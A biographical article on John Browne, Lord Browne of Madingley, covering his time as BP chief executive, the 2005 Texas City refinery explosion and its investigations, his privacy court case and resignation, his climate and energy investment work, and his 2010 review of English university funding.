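# John Browne, Lord Browne of Madingley: oil executive, government adviser and advocate for engineering

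## Education, rise at BP and twelve years as chief executive

John Browne, Lord Browne of Madingley (born 20 February 1948), is a British businessman who ran the oil company BP from June 1995 to May 2007. He turned it into one of the world's largest oil companies. According to the Royal Society's *Lord John Browne FREng FRS*, he was one of the first senior figures in oil and gas to accept the scientific arguments for human-caused climate change. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and US investigators traced it in part to decisions by BP's top management.

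### From apprentice to chief executive

Browne's father was a British Army officer who later worked for the oil company that became BP. Browne joined BP at his father's suggestion in 1966, as a university apprentice, while studying physics at St John's College, Cambridge. He graduated with a first-class degree in 1969. He also holds a master's degree in business from Stanford University.

From 1969 to 1983 he worked in exploration and production, the business of finding and extracting oil and gas, with postings in Anchorage, New York, San Francisco, London and Canada. He then moved into finance, becoming group treasurer in 1984. In April 1986 he went to Cleveland as chief financial officer of Standard Oil of Ohio, which BP controlled and soon owned outright, and in 1987 he took charge of its production business as well. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Lord Browne*, he became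 head of BP Exploration in London in 1989, joined BP's main board in September 1991 and became group chief executive in June 1995.

While running BP, he was also a non-executive director of the chipmaker Intel from 1997 to 2006 and of the bank Goldman Sachs until 2007. Non-executive directors advise and oversee a company but do not manage it.

### Buying size

Oil was cheap in the late 1990s, and the big oil companies responded by buying each other. The few very large private companies that resulted are known as supermajors. BP moved early, agreeing in August 1998 to merge with Amoco, a Chicago company, in a share exchange that valued Amoco at about $48 billion. The deal closed on 31 December. BP gained American refineries, filling stations, chemical plants and a great deal of natural gas. Browne promised investors $2 billion a year in savings.

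Three months after closing that deal, he announced that BP would buy ARCO, of Los Angeles, for about $27 billion and save another $1 billion a year. American competition regulators objected to the control BP would have had over Alaskan oil, so BP had to sell ARCO's Alaskan fields to a rival before it could complete the purchase in April 2000. It kept ARCO's West Coast refineries and its gas fields in Asia.

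The third deal, in 2003, was different because its attraction was oil reserves in Russia, where foreign companies had found it hard to own any. BP paid close to $7 billion in cash and shares for half of a new Russian company, TNK-BP. A group of Russian investors that included Mikhail Fridman owned the other half.

BP had one refinery in North America in 1998 and five by 2000, four of which came with the mergers, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The largest of the five was an ageing Amoco plant at Texas City, 30 miles southeast of Houston.

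### Business units and their contracts

Browne delegated the running of BP's operations. The company divided itself into business units, one of which was Texas City, and gave each unit's leader wide freedom in how to run it. In return, the leader agreed to deliver results written into a performance contract, which affected his pay. Head office in London set the targets, offered support and monitored the figures.

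Managers in such a system deliver what is measured, so the weights in their contracts mattered. Financial results and cost reduction carried the most weight, while health, safety and environment together usually made up less than a fifth. In the Texas City bonus scheme, cost counted for 50 percent of the award and safety for 10 percent, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries to workers.

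That rate leaves out process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks in industrial plants rather than individual injuries such as falls. Amoco had kept a central process safety group under a senior vice president. After the merger, BP dismantled it and handed most of its functions to the business units. This saved money, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that it also meant process safety no longer reported to the senior executives in refining.

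### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting, after a month's maintenance, a unit that made high-octane components for petrol. The trouble began in the unit's 170-foot (52-metre) distillation tower, which separated lighter liquids from heavier ones.

The night shift had started to fill the tower and then stopped. The level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, and the night crew filled the tower above that range. One high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m., but a second, independent alarm that should also have sounded did not. The operator who had done the filling went home about an hour early and left a one-line note in the logbook, so the day shift had little idea of the tower's state. Managers at a morning meeting understood that the startup would not go ahead, because the storage tanks seemed full, but nobody told the crew.

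Shortly before 10 a.m. the day shift began pumping liquid in. The procedure also required them to let liquid out at the bottom, but the operator at the control board believed he had instructions not to send it to storage, so he kept the outlet valve closed. For more than three hours liquid went in and practically none came out. His screen did not show the flows in and out together, and the faulty gauge showed the level falling. At 1:04 p.m. the display showed about 8 feet of liquid, when the true level was 158 feet.

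Soon afterwards the tower overflowed into a pipe that ran from its top down the side. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the bottom from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch. Three relief valves opened, as designed, and stayed open for six minutes. They emptied into a drum with a tall chimney open to the air, a design from the 1950s. A modern system would have sent the discharge to a flare to be burned off safely. Instead, the drum filled up, and flammable liquid shot out of the chimney, fell to the ground and evaporated into a spreading cloud.

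A diesel pickup truck was idling about 25 feet away, and at 1:20 p.m. its engine most likely backfired and lit the cloud. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured another 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. The authorities told 43,000 people to stay indoors, and financial losses passed $1.5 billion.

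### What the investigators found

BP's own investigators emphasised the crew's conduct, and in December 2005 the company named its staff's failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). That finding was correct but incomplete. Federal investigators found that the level had also gone above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's earlier startups over five years. The crew of 23 March did the same, but for longer. They had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and supervisors had started the unit knowing that the gauge needed repair.

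The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also examined decisions by senior management, and many of its findings concerned spending. Cuts had begun under Amoco, when the refinery's fixed costs fell 52 percent between 1992 and 1999. In 1999, after the merger, Browne set a target of cutting the business units' cash costs by at least 25 percent by 2001. The Board's report identifies him only by his title, group chief executive. The head of refining and marketing told his managers that this was more a directive than a loose target. One refinery leader thought the cut unsafe and refused to make all of it. Texas City made nearly the full cut, reducing inspection staff, training courses and fire drills. Spending to keep the plant safe and legally compliant fell 45 percent in a single year.

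Executives in London saw a 2002 study that raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident". Also in 2002, engineers proposed connecting the chimney to a flare, but managers chose a cheaper option. Three workers died at the site in 2004. Late that year refining executives asked for another 25 percent budget cut, and the refinery's leader got less than half of the money restored. The site's business plan for 2005 was dated 15 March, eight days before the explosion, and warned that Texas City would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

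In BP's defence, maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003–2004, and an industry comparison showed that the refinery already spent more on maintenance than similar plants. But a significant part of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns, as one would expect after a decade of putting off repairs. Regulators had also been lax. The federal workplace safety agency had made only one planned process safety inspection of the site, in 1998. After the explosion, it found 301 violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million, the largest penalty the agency had imposed until then.

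BP missed these problems largely because it relied on the injury rate, which mostly counts small, frequent events such as falls and burns. A site can reduce those with training and protective clothing while its pipes corrode. In July 2004 managers at Texas City presented a "best ever" injury rate to the head of refining and marketing. BP also tracked leaks and other losses of containment at the plant, but nobody's bonus depended on them. They rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

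At the Board's urging, BP also set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety management at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found serious process safety problems at all five. Its members agreed with the Board about the injury rate, saying in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion* that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its plants were under control. The panel was more cautious than the Board about funding. It found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but did not conclude that the company had deliberately withheld funds to save money.

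Both bodies held the leadership responsible, and the panel named Browne. He had by then a reputation as the oil executive who took the environment seriously, mainly because of a 1997 speech on climate change. In the passage that MarketWatch (2007) reproduced, the panel judged in hindsight that the refineries would likely have performed better if Browne had shown comparable leadership on process safety. Some newspapers went further. *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses* (Foley, 2007) described a failure of leadership that contributed to the explosion. Strictly, the panel could not have found that, because the causes of the explosion were outside its remit. Browne accepted the panel's report and told reporters, "BP gets it and I get it, too."

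The Board, which investigated the causes, concluded that the chief executive and the directors "did not exercise effective safety oversight". Safety reports reached Browne through several layers of staff, who combined each refinery's figures with the others'. The refining and marketing report for 2004 described real advances and left out the three deaths at Texas City. That makes it more believable that he did not see the danger, though it is a poor defence for the man at the top of the reporting system. He had also had an earlier warning. After a series of accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, he told staff in the company magazine that BP would learn the lessons. British safety inspectors then set out those lessons, which were to track process safety separately from injuries and to have directors monitor the risk of major accidents. The Board found that BP's leaders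 passed the lessons on but never made sure that anyone acted on them.

### Alaska, Deepwater Horizon and Tom Bower's charge

In March 2006 a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay, the Alaskan oil field that BP operated, leaked more than 200,000 gallons of crude onto the tundra. A smaller leak in August led BP to shut down part of the field. The following year a BP subsidiary pleaded guilty to a pollution offence and agreed to pay $20 million.

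Tom Bower, a British journalist and author, describes Browne's cost-cutting as "ruthless" and says that it compromised safety. He considers Browne the person most responsible for a series of accidents from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 workers. Browne has rejected this account as "unsubstantiated" and "wholly inaccurate".

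The official findings on Texas City are closer to Bower's account than to Browne's. The Board listed cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's group executives first among its organisational findings, and one of the cuts it examined began as a target Browne himself had set. But Bower gives less weight than the Board does to Amoco's earlier neglect, the refinery's own managers and the regulators. The Alaskan leaks also involved ageing equipment and poor upkeep, but the guilty plea established only negligence by a subsidiary and did not show that Browne's budgets were to blame.

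The case against Browne is weakest for Deepwater Horizon. The presidential commission on that disaster blamed management failures at BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and many of the decisions it criticised dated from the last weeks of work on the well. Browne had left BP almost three years earlier. BP's failure to learn from Grangemouth lends some support to the argument that he left behind a company with bad habits, but his successor had had time to change its culture.

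### The court case and the resignation

BP announced in July 2006 that Browne would retire at the end of 2008, but in January 2007 it brought the date forward to that July. The Associated Press report *BP chief executive resigns* (2007), published in The University Daily Kansan, connected the change with Texas City and Alaska. Browne was also in court at the time, though the public did not know it.

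On 5 January the *Mail on Sunday* had told BP that it was about to publish an article based on the account of Jeff Chevalier, Browne's partner until early 2006. Browne had never spoken publicly about being gay. The next evening his lawyers obtained a temporary injunction by telephone. Chevalier alleged, among other things, that Browne had let him use BP computers and support staff, had involved BP people in setting up a small business for him, and had shown him confidential BP documents.

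Chevalier had also told the newspaper how the two men met. Browne lied to his lawyers, saying that this account was untrue and that he and Chevalier had met by chance while exercising in Battersea Park, London. His lawyers, unaware of the lie, presented his version to the court. Browne did not correct it in two witness statements, while his side attacked Chevalier as a liar who depended on drink and drugs. He withdrew it on 20 January, after Chevalier had rebutted it in detail and the newspaper's solicitors had asked whether he still maintained it. He apologised and said that he had panicked.

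The High Court judge, Eady (2007), wrote in *Browne v Associated Newspapers Ltd* that Browne "quite deliberately, and casually, chose to lie to the court". He also objected to Browne's readiness to "trash" Chevalier's reputation, and noted that Chevalier's medical records gave virtually no support to the claims about drink and drugs. He considered referring the matter to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer, but decided against it because mentioning the behaviour in the judgment was "probably sufficient penalty".

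Browne lost on the main points for reasons other than his lie. Under the Human Rights Act, someone who wants to stop publication before a trial must show that he is likely to win at the trial. Eady thought Browne was likely to win over private talk at home and at dinner parties, and kept the injunction on those matters. But he held that a chief executive could not reasonably expect the law to hide allegations about the use of company staff and documents from the shareholders and directors whose job it was to judge them, even if the allegations turned out to be trivial. In the Court of Appeal, Clarke, Buxton and Keene (2007) agreed in *Browne v Associated Newspapers*, and added that the newspaper could report the bare fact of the relationship, since the other allegations would make no sense without it. The judges removed the details of how the couple met from the public judgment but, because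 Browne had lied to conceal them, would not forbid the newspaper to print them.

On 1 May 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused Browne permission to appeal, according to *Browne judgments available on BAILII database* (LSEMediaPaL, 2007). The two judgments became public and he resigned the same day. In BP's announcement, which Investegate carried, he denied any improper conduct relating to the company. The chairman, Peter Sutherland, said the board had reviewed the evidence at Browne's request and found the claims of misuse of company assets "unfounded or insubstantive".

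No court ever tested that conclusion. Eady had said that he could not determine the truth without full disclosure and cross-examination. He did record that Browne accepted that his assistant had helped with secretarial tasks for Chevalier's business, and that some confidential BP material had turned up on computers that Chevalier passed to relatives in Canada. By leaving when he did, Browne gave up a bonus of more than £3.5 million and a share award worth up to about £12 million, according to figures in the Mail & Guardian. Nine days later he also left the board of Goldman Sachs.

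## Climate change and energy investment, from BP to BeyondNetZero

While Browne was enlarging BP through mergers, he also broke with the rest of the oil industry over climate change.

### The Stanford speech

On 19 May 1997, Browne told an audience at Stanford University that leading scientists had reached "an effective consensus" that people were influencing the climate. In his *Climate Change Speech* (1997) he added that large uncertainties remained about cause and effect, but said it was time to act "because the possibility can't be ignored". He ruled out sudden restrictions on fossil fuels, which he thought would conflict with economic growth and discriminate against developing countries.

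Browne committed BP to controlling its own carbon dioxide emissions, paying for more research, joining projects abroad that cut emissions or protected forests, developing alternative energy and taking part in the policy debate. Few of these commitments had numerical targets. The main exception was solar power, where BP aimed for sales of $1 billion within a decade. He said solar would supplement oil and gas rather than replace them.

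BP's promise on emissions covered only its own operations, which by Browne's figures released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year. He put the total, including the fuel that customers burned, at about 95 million tonnes, so the promise applied to less than a tenth of it.

Even so, the speech caused a stir. In the Los Angeles Times' *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*, an unnamed industry figure said, "He's out of the church." Browne later attributed the remark to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, but at the time one of the institute's senior executives played the speech down as nothing unusual. A staff member of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, offered "One cheer for BP." That year BP also left the Global Climate Coalition, which Mother Jones' *BP's Slick Greenwashing* (2010) calls the industry's climate change denial group. Few oil companies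 followed at first. Browne told Murray (2022), in *Former BP Head Reflects on His Call for Climate Action*, that most of his peers had considered the matter "eminently ignorable".

### Trading permits inside BP

In 1998 Browne announced that BP would cut the greenhouse gas emissions from its operations to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. Environmental Defense Fund's *EDF Praises BP'S Commitment To Cutting Greenhouse Pollutants* pointed out that this was double the cut that industrialised countries had agreed to in the Kyoto Protocol. The Fund, an American environmental group, was not neutral, because it had worked with BP on the method.

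Emissions trading caps total emissions and lets those who cut more sell permits to those who cut less. BP tried it on 12 business units and extended it to the whole company in 2000. A central task force set a cap for the year and divided it into permits, which it handed out mainly according to each unit's past emissions. A unit that expected to exceed its allowance could cut its emissions or buy permits from another unit. One with permits to spare could sell them or save some for the following year.

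Nicholls explains in *Oil firms learn trading lessons* that BP kept shadow accounts instead of exchanging real money, because tax authorities might have seen payments between units in different countries as a way of moving profits. Managers did have their pay at stake, since emissions targets were one item on the scorecards that helped determine it.

Victor and House (2006) interviewed BP managers and traders for *BP's emissions trading system*, the only independent account of how the scheme worked. BIEE's slides *Carbon Pricing* (2019) reproduce their main figures. The cap for 2000 required a cut of only 1 percent, which proved too easy, and permits traded at an average of $7.60 per tonne of carbon dioxide. For 2001 the task force generally gave each unit permits for 91 percent of its 1998 emissions. The average price rose to almost $40, and units traded permits for 4.5 million tonnes, about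 5 percent of BP's emissions. At the end of that year BP's emissions were 10.6 percent below their 1990 level.

By its own count, BP had met its target eight years early and, according to its *Speech by Chief Executive* (2002), at no net cost. The company estimated that it had saved more than $650 million, partly by using less energy and partly by selling natural gas it had previously burned off or released into the air.

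Victor and House found that most of BP's reductions needed no capital budget, and that all of them made economic sense without any income from permits. BP had been wasting gas and energy that it could have saved at a profit. BP's climate change manager, Mark Akhurst, told Nicholls that the company would not have met its target so quickly without trading, but also that trading had raised the profile of emissions among managers. These accounts are consistent if the scheme worked mainly by making managers look for waste. In that case, it is weaker evidence that a carbon price can force companies to make expensive cuts.

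BP suspended trading at the end of 2001 and did not resume it, so the scheme never faced that harder test. Most unit managers were relieved. Akhurst said that the easy reductions were gone and that further ones needed large investments, which a system of yearly permits could not support. The scheme did, however, help persuade the British government to set up its own trading system.

Browne returned to Stanford in March 2002 with a new target of holding BP's net emissions at their lower level for another decade. BP planned to increase oil and gas output by 5.5 percent a year, which he expected to raise emissions from 80 million to 130 million tonnes by 2012 without further action. Greater efficiency would prevent about half of the increase. For the rest, BP would largely count credits for selling cleaner products, a looser standard than measuring emissions from its own operations. A BP slide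 in EPA's *Fostering Emissions Reductions* (2016) records that the company retired the target in 2008, the year after Browne left.

### "Beyond Petroleum"

In 2000 BP adopted a green and yellow sunburst logo and the slogan "beyond petroleum". The rebranding campaign cost $200 million, according to Mother Jones. Greenpeace replied that BP stood for "Burning the Planet", as BuildingGreen's *BP Solarex Renamed BP Solar* (2000) reported. CorpWatch's *BP: Beyond Petroleum or Beyond Preposterous?* compared the $45 million BP had paid for the solar company Solarex with the $26.5 billion it had spent on ARCO. This criticism is a charge of greenwashing, which means spending more on an environmentally friendly image than on environmental measures.

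BP made its largest commitment to alternative energy five years later. In November 2005 BP (2005) announced a new business, BP Alternative Energy, that could invest $8 billion over ten years, or $0.8 billion a year. BP's *Capital expenditure* lists total capital expenditure of $14.1 billion in 2005 and $17.2 billion in 2006, so the plan amounted to roughly 5 or 6 percent of the company's investment. BP meant to split the first $1.8 billion, over three years, about equally between solar, wind, hydrogen and gas-fired power stations. Solar and wind together would therefore have received about 2 percent of BP's investment.

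Friends of the Earth, another environmental group, welcomed the plan but thought it small for a company of BP's size. Browne denied that it was a public relations exercise, and BP said the period of experimenting with low-carbon business was over, according to the Mail & Guardian's *BP to build world's biggest alternative power business* (2005).

Twenty years later, in *Honey, I Shrunk the Oil And Gas Sector* (2025), an episode of the podcast Cleaning Up, he described it differently. He said that BP's renewables work was "literally an experiment", part of a broader research portfolio, and that $8 billion over ten years was not a big number. The spending figures support this description. But he in effect conceded much of what the critics said about the slogan, because a company running an experiment at the edge of its business was not going beyond petroleum.

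Browne says that critics who accused BP of greenwashing wrongly assumed it wanted to distract attention from its main business. The emissions cut supports him, since it was real and BP made it before the law required one. *Lord Browne Reveals All*, by Oil Change International, a campaign group that often attacked him, also credited him with shunning Canada's tar sands, an especially polluting source of oil. He has admitted that BP could not be consistent from the start, and that it took a long time to control the burning of waste gas. In The Sustainabilist's *Dialogue with Lord Browne* (2019), he wished the company had moved sooner and more boldly, though he thought investors and governments had not been ready.

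Other critics think BP should never have tried. Doshi argues in *BP's Lord Browne is Still Aiming to Go 'Beyond Petroleum'* that the rebrand began two decades of decline relative to the American oil companies. He writes that BP's market value has barely grown since 2000, while ExxonMobil's and Chevron's have multiplied. But 5 percent of the investment budget is too little to explain a gap of that size, and Doshi does not mention Deepwater Horizon, which cost BP tens of billions of dollars.

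He also treats Browne's strategy as the same as that of Bernard Looney, who became chief executive in 2020. But Looney planned to cut oil and gas output by 40 percent within a decade, while Browne had planned to increase it. BP abandoned Looney's course in 2025, and Norman (2026), in *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn*, reports that the retreat may lead to a write-down of that size. Because the two strategies differed, such a loss would be little evidence about the merits of Browne's.

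The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an American advocacy group, says BP's green effort was too short-lived and accuses the company of rejecting Browne's call to take responsibility for climate change.

### Riverstone, Cuadrilla and L1 Energy

After BP, Browne joined Riverstone Holdings, a private equity firm that invests in energy companies. In *A fractured future* (2013), a speech at the London School of Economics, he described himself as co-head of a £4.5 billion renewable energy fund, the largest of its kind in the world. The firm had invested in a Spanish solar company before Spain's government retroactively cut payments for solar power. Browne concluded that unstable policy makes clean energy more expensive, because investors demand higher returns to cover the risk.

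Riverstone also backed Cuadrilla, a British shale gas exploration company, which Browne chaired. He joked that some people would think he had "re-entered an old church". Extracting shale gas requires hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which cracks rock by pumping fluid into it at high pressure. Opponents feared that fracking would contaminate drinking water. Browne replied that there were no known cases of groundwater contamination as a direct result of fracturing.

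Browne argued that shale gas could help the climate by replacing coal, because a gas-fired power station emits about half as much carbon dioxide as a coal-fired one. By his figures, burning all the world's proven gas reserves would produce only 40 percent of the remaining emissions allowable by 2050, while burning half its coal would produce more than twice the allowable total. His case depended on wells leaking very little methane, gas displacing coal, and carbon-free energy eventually replacing gas. This was reasonable in 2013, when Britain burned a lot of coal. Britain has since almost stopped burning coal without producing shale gas commercially, so there, at least, shale gas proved unnecessary for replacing coal.

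In 2015 Browne left Cuadrilla to become executive chairman of L1 Energy, according to the encyclopedia article *John Browne, Baron Browne of Madingley*. L1 Energy was the oil and gas arm of LetterOne, an investment company backed by Mikhail Fridman, one of BP's former partners in TNK-BP. That year the British energy secretary, Ed Davey, blocked its purchase of 12 North Sea gas fields because sanctions on Russia over Ukraine might have disrupted their operation. LetterOne first said it would fight the decision but then gave way, as Browne told the BBC in *Lord Browne: Firms should stop pushing people around*. In 2019 LetterOne merged its German oil and gas company, DEA, with Wintershall, a subsidiary of the chemicals company BASF, and kept a minority stake in the new company, Wintershall Dea.

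The Guardian's *Ex-BP boss John Browne* (2019) asked Browne how he reconciled business dealings like these with his convictions. He replied that it would take a long time to remove oil and coal from the energy system. He later told Murray that if the big Western oil companies closed, OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, would produce the oil instead. This is a good reason to doubt that closures would solve the problem, but a weaker reason to help build a new oil and gas company.

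### BeyondNetZero

Browne moved back towards clean energy in 2021, when he founded BeyondNetZero with General Atlantic, an American investment firm. The fund buys stakes in growing companies, and by December 2025 it had invested almost all of its $3.5 billion in about 15 of them.

To qualify, a company must promise good private equity returns and reduce greenhouse gases faster than science-based targets require. These targets set out how quickly a company should cut its emissions if the world is to meet its goals for limiting global warming. Browne calls a company that moves faster "beyond net zero".

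Sun King, one of the fund's holdings, sells rooftop solar systems in sub-Saharan Africa and has 10 million customers. The systems can run lights and charge phones, and the bigger ones can charge a scooter. They compete on price with kerosene and diesel, so each sale can reduce the fuel a household burns. Browne told Cleaning Up that 97 percent of the customers pay on time.

Another holding, Technosylva, meets the emissions test less clearly. It forecasts where power lines might start wildfires so that electricity companies can switch those lines off. Browne presented this as adaptation to climate change, which is useful but different from cutting emissions. He gave no figure for the emissions avoided by the whole portfolio.

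The fund avoids capital-intensive projects. It has invested in services for wind farms but does not generate wind power, and Sun King installs solar systems without manufacturing the panels. Browne takes larger risks with his family's money, backing early work on materials that absorb carbon dioxide.

### Browne's position in 2025 and 2026

Browne still thinks the world cannot replace oil and gas quickly. He told Cleaning Up that trying would also be undesirable, because there are not yet enough technologies to take their place. But he rejects the energy historian Daniel Yergin's view that clean energy merely adds to fossil fuels. If that were true, he said, fossil fuel use would be growing much faster. This goes further than his position in 1997, when he called solar power additional to oil and gas.

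Browne wants governments and companies to deploy clean technology that is already commercial, while continuing research and preparing for the warming they fail to prevent. In *Earth doesn't recognise national boundaries*, an article for The Independent, he wrote that wind and solar power already competed with the cheapest fossil fuels but needed better storage and grids. He called it "wrong and dangerous" to base energy security on oil and gas alone, and was equally critical of people who expected net zero targets to cause an overnight transition.

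Browne's most specific proposal is to pay for part of energy security out of general taxation, as governments do for armies. European electricity bills carry costs that he thinks serve the whole nation, such as modernising old grids. Moving some of these costs to taxpayers would make electricity cheaper relative to gas and petrol, and so encourage people to switch. He has not said how much taxpayers should take on.

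In 2026 the war in Iran pushed up wholesale gas prices by more than 65 percent. Browne responded in The Spectator with *Britain must learn from its energy crises*, writing that Britain had no energy strategy, only "a collection of incoherent policies". That November he gave an interview to The House, a magazine about Parliament. *Ex-BP Boss Lord Browne* (White, 2026) took a headline from his remark that there is "a very fine alley between the good and the bad", and described him as "a man re-examining his own legacy".

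## The university fees review, government boards and the House of Lords

Browne joined the House of Lords, the unelected upper house of Parliament, in 2001, while he was still running BP. He took on a larger role in public policy after he left the company, when ministers asked him to redesign the funding of English universities and then to bring business people onto the boards of government departments.

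### A "people's peer"

Prime ministers had traditionally chosen new peers in private. In 2000 Tony Blair's government set up the independent House of Lords Appointments Commission to find members with no party allegiance, through a process closer to a job application. According to the Commission's *Report on First Term 2000* (2003), anyone eligible could nominate themselves, and the published criteria included significant achievement, integrity, independence from any party and enough time to do the work. The Commission received 3,166 nominations, interviewed the 51 people it judged most outstanding and recommended 15 of them, including Browne.

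The press called them "people's peers", which raised expectations that the list did not meet. According to Hansard (2002), the MP Paul Flynn complained that the Commission had picked seven knights and three professors, and that one in three of the new peers had spoken only once, in their maiden speech. Browne was one of the knights. The government defended the list by saying that the 15 had skills that would help the Lords scrutinise and revise legislation (Hansard, 2002).

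Browne sits as a crossbench peer, so he belongs to no party group and no party managers tell him how to vote. Flynn's complaint was about the whole group, but Browne, who was chief executive of BP and sat on the boards of Intel and Goldman Sachs, did not obviously meet the criterion about time. However, the Commission said it hoped new peers would contribute especially when Parliament dealt with their own field, which requires less time than regular attendance.

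### University fees before the review

In November 2009 the Labour government asked Browne to chair an independent review of university funding in England. Labour had promised such a review in 2004 to win over its own MPs, who had nearly defeated a plan for fees of £3,000 a year. Browne's seven-member panel questioned 36 witnesses and visited 13 institutions. By the time it reported, on 12 October 2010, a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had replaced Labour.

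English students had paid fees since 1998, at first £1,000 a year (Department for Education, 2025). From 2006 they could borrow the fee and repay it after graduating. By 2010 universities could charge up to £3,290 a year. Graduates repaid 9 percent of their earnings above £15,000, their debt grew only with inflation, and the government wrote off anything left after 25 years. Universities also received a block grant for teaching and could not freely admit more students.

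In *Securing a sustainable future for higher education* (2010), the Independent Review of Higher Education Funding & Student Finance found that the 2006 fees had not reduced full-time participation, because students could defer them. But the panel criticised the system because every university charged the maximum for every course, which made the cap a standard price, and because popular universities could not grow to meet demand. It also objected that even the best-paid graduates received a subsidy, typically worth £3,000, because nobody paid interest above inflation.

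### No cap, but a levy

Browne's panel proposed abolishing the cap on tuition fees. The government would lend students the fee and write off whatever they did not repay, so a university could charge a high fee for a course that led to poorly paid jobs, collect all the money and leave taxpayers to cover the unpaid loans.

The panel proposed a levy under which universities would keep everything they charged up to £6,000 a year, and the government would take a rising share of each £1,000 above that.

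| Annual fee | Levy on the last £1,000 | University keeps |
|---|---|---|
| £6,000 | none | £6,000 |
| £7,000 | 40% | £6,600 |
| £8,000 | 45% | £7,150 |
| £9,000 | 50% | £7,650 |
| £10,000 | 55% | £8,100 |
| £11,000 | 65% | £8,450 |
| £12,000 | 75% | £8,700 |

A university that raised its fee from £11,000 to £12,000 would gain only £250 per student. The rates were the same for all universities. Lower rates for universities whose graduates repaid more would have rewarded them for recruiting only students likely to earn well.

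In return the panel wanted to end most of the block grant, so that money would follow students to the universities they chose. Public subsidy would continue for priority subjects. According to *The Browne Review*, a University of Huddersfield summary for its staff, the two cheapest groups of subjects, which were largely taught in classrooms, would lose their teaching subsidy, and laboratory and clinical subjects would receive less. The panel also proposed 10 percent more student places.

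### What graduates would repay

Students would pay nothing while they studied, and afterwards would repay 9 percent of earnings above £21,000. A graduate earning £30,000 would repay £810 a year, compared with £1,350 under the existing rules.

Graduates would pay less each year, but many would pay for longer. Debts would be larger, and those who earned enough would pay interest of 2.2 percent above inflation. On a debt of £30,000, the figure the panel used in its illustration, interest above inflation would come to £660 a year, so our graduate's £810 would reduce the debt by only about £150 in real terms. Lower earners would pay no interest above inflation, or get part of it back. The government would write off any remaining debt after 30 years instead of 25.

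The panel expected only the top 40 percent of earners to repay in full, and the bottom 20 percent to pay less than before. It also proposed more support for living costs. A student from a household with an income of £25,000 would receive £7,000 a year in grant and loan, up from £6,403. Part-time students, who had to pay their fees upfront, would also get fee loans if they studied at a third of the full-time rate or more.

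### What the coalition changed

The coalition accepted Browne's approach to repayment, including the £21,000 threshold and the 30-year limit. It extended fee loans to part-time students and cut teaching grants sharply. But it refused to abolish the cap on fees. From 2012 universities could charge up to £9,000, but those charging more than £6,000 had to agree to measures to widen access. The interest rate for high earners was 3 percentage points above inflation, higher than the panel had wanted. The House of Commons approved the new fees in December 2010 by only 21 votes. The vote was especially painful for the Liberal Democrats, whose candidates had pledged before the election to oppose any increase.

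The government also dropped the levy. Under Browne's design, a university that raised its fee from £8,000 to £9,000 would have kept £500 of the increase. Under the coalition's, it kept the full £1,000. Most universities soon charged the maximum or close to it, as the panel had warned they would under any cap. The English system in place since 2012 thus follows Browne's design for graduates, but it caps the fees universities can charge, which he did not want, and has no levy to restrain them.

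### The argument over a market in degrees

Browne called his plan "a radical departure". *The Independent Review of Higher Education Funding* (2014), by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, concluded that the proposed system was essentially the same as the existing one. Students would still study free at the point of use, fees would still vary in principle, and the government would still pay the university and recover the money later. That is a fair description of the plan from a student's perspective, but the change was large for universities, which would lose most of a guaranteed grant and have to compete for students.

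The panel argued for charging graduates on the grounds that they gain more from their degrees than the public does. It cited research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which put the private benefits of a British degree at over 50 percent more than the public ones. It also argued that people who never went to university should not bear the whole cost through their taxes. The panel considered a graduate tax, which would also have made high earners pay more, but objected that graduates could end up paying several times the cost of their degree and that the tax would take decades to raise enough money.

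The review argued for a market because competition would improve teaching more surely than central planning. Many academics disagreed. In March 2011 more than 600 from Oxford and Cambridge called for a halt to the new fees and for a public commission of inquiry (Garner, 2011, *Hundreds of Oxbridge dons demand inquiry into tuition fees*). They said universities were having to "fly blind" because the government wanted them to plan for higher fees before it had published the details.

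The plan itself also had a problem. A market needs buyers who care about price, but a graduate's repayments depend on income, not on the size of the debt. Someone who will never clear the loan pays the same whether the fee was £6,000 or £9,000, and the panel estimated that most graduates would be in that position. Income-based repayment made high fees tolerable, but it also gave students little reason to look for low ones. The levy would have put some pressure on universities instead, so removing it damaged Browne's market more than the cap did.

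The panel went too far in calling a degree "a risk free activity". The government carried most of the financial risk of the loan, but students still gave up years of earnings for a qualification that might not pay off. The panel's figure of more than £100,000 in extra lifetime earnings was for the average graduate, so it doesn't show how widely graduates' gains varied.

Events have mostly supported Browne's view that debt would not keep people away. Applications fell in 2012, the first year of the higher fees, but then recovered, and the share of English 18-year-olds going to university later reached record levels. The number of new part-time undergraduates, however, roughly halved in the five years after the review, despite the new loans. That decline had begun earlier, so higher fees are only part of the explanation, but older people with jobs and mortgages seem to have been much less willing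 to borrow.

### Fees and loans in 2026

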